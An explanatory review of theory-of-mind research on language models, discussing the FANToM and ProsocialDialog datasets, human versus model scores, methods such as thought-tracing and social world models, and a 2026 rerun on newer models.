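The students' success rate of 87.5 per cent has a wide margin of error because it comes from only 32 sets. The Wilson method, a common way to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, includes every true success rate p for which |0.875 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/32), which gives a range of 72 to 95 per cent. This range is probably too narrow, because each student solved about three sets and the same person's results tend to be similar. Even allowing for that, GPT-4's 2023 scores are far below it. The margin matters more for recent models such as GPT-5.5, which scored 67.4 per cent in a 2026 rerun on a sample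 of the sets (*frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*).

The students also had fewer questions to get right than the models, because they answered the choice question and both lists but none of the yes/no questions. Kim and colleagues considered the yes/no questions redundant for them, which is reasonable, since someone who has just listed David will almost certainly say that David knows. But a model's All score includes those questions, and they made a large difference for the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL. It got 78.7 per cent of the answerability lists right, but only 55.9 per cent of the sets when it also had to answer the matching yes/no questions correctly.

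Flan-T5 XL's combined score on the three question types that the students answered could have been as high as 75.0 per cent, just inside the students' interval. Much of the apparent gap between it and people may therefore come from questions that no person answered. The same is not true of GPT-4, because its combined score on those three types could not have exceeded 51.1 per cent, even with chain-of-thought.

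### "In any manner"

Kim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind has "not yet emerged in any manner" in language models, and Kim repeated the phrase in the post for AI2. The results show that none of the thirteen models could reliably keep track of who knew what in small talk between strangers. But "in any manner" is too strong, because the results don't rule out a partial or unreliable ability. GPT-4 was right about more than half of the individual characters, across all six question types.

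A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to other minds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that deliberately difficult test items may measure general reasoning as well. They also distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation, and FANToM measures only the answers. It requires those answers to be consistent, which makes it harder to pass by a shortcut, since one that works for a choice question may fail on a list. This requirement does much less to explain a failure, because the All score is the same whether a model lost track of Kailey, left David off a list or overlooked the sentence about the dog.

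## How has later work used them, and do the findings still hold?

Developers have used ProsocialDialog mainly to train chatbots and the programs that moderate them. FANToM has become a test for new models and methods, and the gap between models and people on it has narrowed since 2023. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 had an All score of 67.4 per cent, compared with 26.6 for the best GPT-4 run of 2023 and 87.5 for the students. Models are still worse at listing everyone who knows something than at choosing between two possible beliefs.

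### ProsocialDialog in later chatbots and filters

COSMO, the chatbot that Kim recommends over Prost, comes from the SODA project. For *SODA* (2022), Kim, Hessel and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 write about 1.5 million conversations. For each one, the model expanded a fact about everyday social life, taken from an existing database, into a short story and then into a dialogue. The researchers trained COSMO on these conversations and on ProsocialDialog. The main comparisons with other chatbots measured how natural the replies were in ordinary conversation, so they don't show whether COSMO objects to bad behaviour better than Prost does.

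Some later work used the safety labels without the rules of thumb. In 2023 the AI company Together released GPT-JT-Moderation-6B, which assigns a message one of ProsocialDialog's five labels. Developers can use it to override a chatbot's reply. Its training data, OIG-moderation, is a collection from the open-data group LAION that includes ProsocialDialog. The dialogue safety track of DSTC 12, a 2025 research competition, also drew on the dataset.

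A moderation model of this kind keeps only half of Canary's design. It can flag the overdose remark but doesn't give the chatbot a rule to explain, so a system that overrides the reply falls back on something like the stock line that ProsocialDialog was meant to replace. It also inherits the labelling scheme, in which one worker's vote was enough for "needs intervention". That was a cautious choice for a label that prompts a closer look, but it has a greater downside if the label cuts off the conversation.

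In *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning* (2024), Das and Srihari report that models trained on adversarial data, such as conversations that open with troubling remarks, still miss subtle unsafe moments that come up naturally in casual talk, and sometimes reply inappropriately in harmless conversations. This is plausible for ProsocialDialog, because nearly all its conversations start with an obvious problem. Das and Srihari still used ProsocialDialog, combining it with *The Moral Integrity Corpus* and a training method that teaches a model to tell socially appropriate replies from inappropriate ones.

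### Thought-tracing, step by step

Kim later looked for a way to improve a model's theory-of-mind answers without retraining it. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduced thought-tracing, a procedure in which a model keeps several guesses about one person's mind and revises them as events unfold. Its structure is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that use a series of observations to track something hidden.

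Kailey, for example, missed the talk about Linda's dog. The model first marks which sentences in the conversation are Kailey's actions or remarks, and notes what Kailey perceived at each point. It then writes four guesses in ordinary language about what Kailey is thinking, and gives each a weight of one quarter. At every later step, it updates each guess to fit what has happened since.

Whenever Kailey says or does something, the model estimates how likely this would be if each guess were true. It picks from six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the program turns these into weights that add up to one:

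w_i = p(a | h_i) / Σ_j p(a | h_j)

Here h_i is one of the guesses and a is what Kailey did. Suppose Kailey comes back and asks what kind of dog Linda has. Two guesses in which Kailey doesn't know the breed might each score 0.9, and two in which Kailey does might each score 0.1. The weights are then 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.

When a few guesses hold most of the weight, computation spent on the rest is largely wasted. The program checks for this with the effective sample size, usually calculated as 1/Σw², which is about 2.4 in this example and would be 4 if the weights were equal. If it falls below a set threshold, the program draws four new guesses from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so likely guesses get copied and unlikely ones tend to disappear. If the guesses become too similar, the model paraphrases them. At the end it writes a weighted summary of each step, which is added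 to the text it reads before answering. The tracing itself never uses the benchmark's questions.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 64 of FANToM's short conversations. The table gives All scores in per cent.

| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 32.1 |
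| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

Gemini was the only model for which thought-tracing alone clearly beat chain-of-thought, but every model scored highest with the two combined. The sample is small. Most of the scores are multiples of about 1.9 points, which suggests around 53 question sets, so GPT-4o's gain from 40.7 to 54.7 is about seven sets.

The notes on what the person perceived seem to be the most useful part of thought-tracing, and the simplest. When the team removed them, the All score fell by 17.0 points for GPT-4o and 20.8 for Gemini, and Llama's fell from 9.4 to zero. Giving every guess the same weight did not lower GPT-4o's score, but it lowered the other two models' scores by 2.5 to 5.7 points. The weights may matter less here because people making small talk seldom say things that reveal what they missed.

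### Did reasoning models solve it?

Kim and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1 scored between 28.3 and 37.9 per cent, depending on its effort setting, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 37.9. The smaller o3-mini scored at most 1.9. GPT-4o, an ordinary model told to think step by step, had scored 40.7. The team concluded that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning.

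The scores do not fully support that conclusion. The reasoning models needed extra instructions about answer format and scored much lower without them, so some of the failures may have been about format. The paper's text also says that o1 did best on FANToM at low effort, but its table shows the score rising with effort.

The same paper reports a more worrying result on another benchmark, Paraphrased ToMi, a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories. There, o3-mini at high effort answered 99.5 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5 per cent of the true-belief ones, which should be easier. A model would produce this pattern if it answered every such story as though someone in it were mistaken. In 2023, Ullman had found similar errors, as had Shapira and colleagues.

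De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, read the evidence more favourably. They argue that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and adds little new ability. Their FANToM figures come from the thought-tracing paper, so they are not a second measurement. The figures fit the argument, because the advantage of reasoning models over models that answer directly was clearest on FANToM, where one inconsistent answer fails a whole set of questions. But the comparison leaves out GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score, and that score suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing out the reasoning and doesn't require special training.

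The better evidence comes from De Haan and colleagues' own experiments with new versions of Ullman's altered stories. Claude earned 71 per cent of the available points with reasoning on and 50 per cent with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why. No model earned full points when the container was transparent or the object lay in plain view on top of it. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these cases require picturing the scene. That is possible, but in its reasoning on one of them Claude described the story as a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that would be correct in the classic version.

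### Training on the test

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, directly on theory of mind. They used reinforcement learning on every combination of FANToM's two-option belief questions and two collections of stories, rewarding the model for correct answers.

Training raised the model's score on the kind of FANToM question it had trained on from 27.0 per cent with chain-of-thought to more than 90. On FANToM's list questions, which were not used in training, the untrained model averaged 43.0 per cent. The best trained version, which had trained only on the two story collections, averaged 45.9. The version trained on FANToM alone scored 40.9, slightly worse than the untrained model.

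Both kinds of question depend on who heard what, so a model that had learned to track this should have improved on both. The model more likely learned a cue in the two options, such as how many words each shares with the conversation, although Sarangi and Salam had added true-belief and factual questions to discourage such shortcuts. The experiment tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may learn differently. Still, the result suggests that a high score on one FANToM format is weak evidence that a model tracks who heard what, if it may have trained on that format.

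### Writing down who heard what

Other methods build on the step that mattered most in thought-tracing. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Kim, have a model turn a conversation into a structured record. For each moment, the record lists the situation, what each person observed and did and, where relevant, what they thought. The same model or a second one then answers the questions using both the conversation and the record.

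In the paper's 2026 revision, records written by OpenAI's o3 raised the average All score of seven models from 38.5 to 49.6 per cent. The score for o1 rose from 41.5 to 62.3, which the paper presents as a 51 per cent relative improvement. The direct-reasoning scores also show how much the set-up matters. R1 scored 49.1 in this paper and 37.9 in the thought-tracing paper, although both papers used 64 short conversations with 1,086 questions.

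Part of the gain on FANToM may come from a hint in the instructions for writing the record, which state that people who leave a conversation cannot perceive it until they rejoin. FANToM was designed to test whether models make this inference, and the models that answered without a record were not given the hint. On a different benchmark, a plain bulleted list worked as well as the structured format, so the benefit comes from what the record contains.

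Two methods from 2026 were scored by accuracy on individual belief questions, a much easier measure than the All score. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) asks the model to write out what a character does and does not know before it answers. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 87.3 per cent, from 79.9 per cent with ordinary chain-of-thought. Earlier methods had the model delete the events a character missed, but models often deleted the wrong ones.

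Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, reconstruct what one person thinks another believes. To work out what David thinks Kailey believes, the program first reconstructs what David witnessed, then uses only that version to work out what Kailey witnessed. On 324 belief questions, GPT-5.4 scored 88.0 per cent with chain-of-thought and 97.5 per cent with this method. The most comparable human score is the students' 93.8 per cent on the belief choice questions, from only 32 sets. A recent model using this method is therefore probably about as accurate as people on single questions about belief. Its remaining errors included treating someone who heard only the end of a discussion as if they had heard all of it.

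### The 2026 rerun

The rerun tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on FANToM without any of these methods. All four had an All score above 60 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had the highest, at 67.4. Newer models have come out since, so the current gap may be smaller.

The rerun's author compares this with a best GPT-4 score of 12.3 per cent in 2023, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The June version of GPT-4 got that score by answering directly. If the newer models reasoned before answering, as models of their generation usually do, it is fairer to compare them with GPT-4's chain-of-thought score of 26.6 per cent.

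The two tests also differed. To save time and money, the rerun used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the benchmark's mix of questions. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the answers in place of the original text-matching rules and distance test. It probably accepted some good answers that the old rules would have rejected, but it can also make mistakes. These differences could explain some of the improvement, but they are unlikely to explain forty points of it.

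A score of 67.4 per cent on 174 sets has a Wilson interval of about 60 to 74 per cent, which barely overlaps with the students' 72 to 95 per cent. The students skipped the yes/no questions, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because they also did better than the models on the questions about who could answer and who had access to the information.

The errors also resemble those of earlier models. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard the story. In another conversation, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left people off a list unless they had explicitly shown that they knew something. Chain-of-thought had also made this error more common in 2023.

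### Collin, Nina and Elena

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin explains a family New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is what Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition.

According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about it, because she wasn't there. The tested model answered that Collin thinks she does know, because Collin has apparently mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as good. The language model that wrote the conversation may have mixed up two names, in which case the tested model's answer fits the text as written, while the key fits the story that was intended.

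A reader of the rerun argued more broadly that a wrong answer could come from a model consistently applying a different reading of the conversation. The benchmark assumes one correct account of who is present and what they heard, but a model might organise the conversation around something else, such as who Collin thinks he is talking to. The rerun's author agreed that this was a competing explanation, and suggested that benchmarks should also examine the reasoning behind an answer.

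The objection works for Collin but not for Nathaniel, who arrived after the story was over on any reading. It also probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since the students faced the same kind of answer key and failed about one set in eight, while GPT-5.5 failed about one in three. But a student might treat a wrong name as a slip where a model takes it literally, so the students' score is only a rough guide to how many sets are faulty. Examining the models' reasoning would help to find the faulty sets, although, as de Haan and colleagues also note, the reasoning a model writes out is not always what led to its answer.
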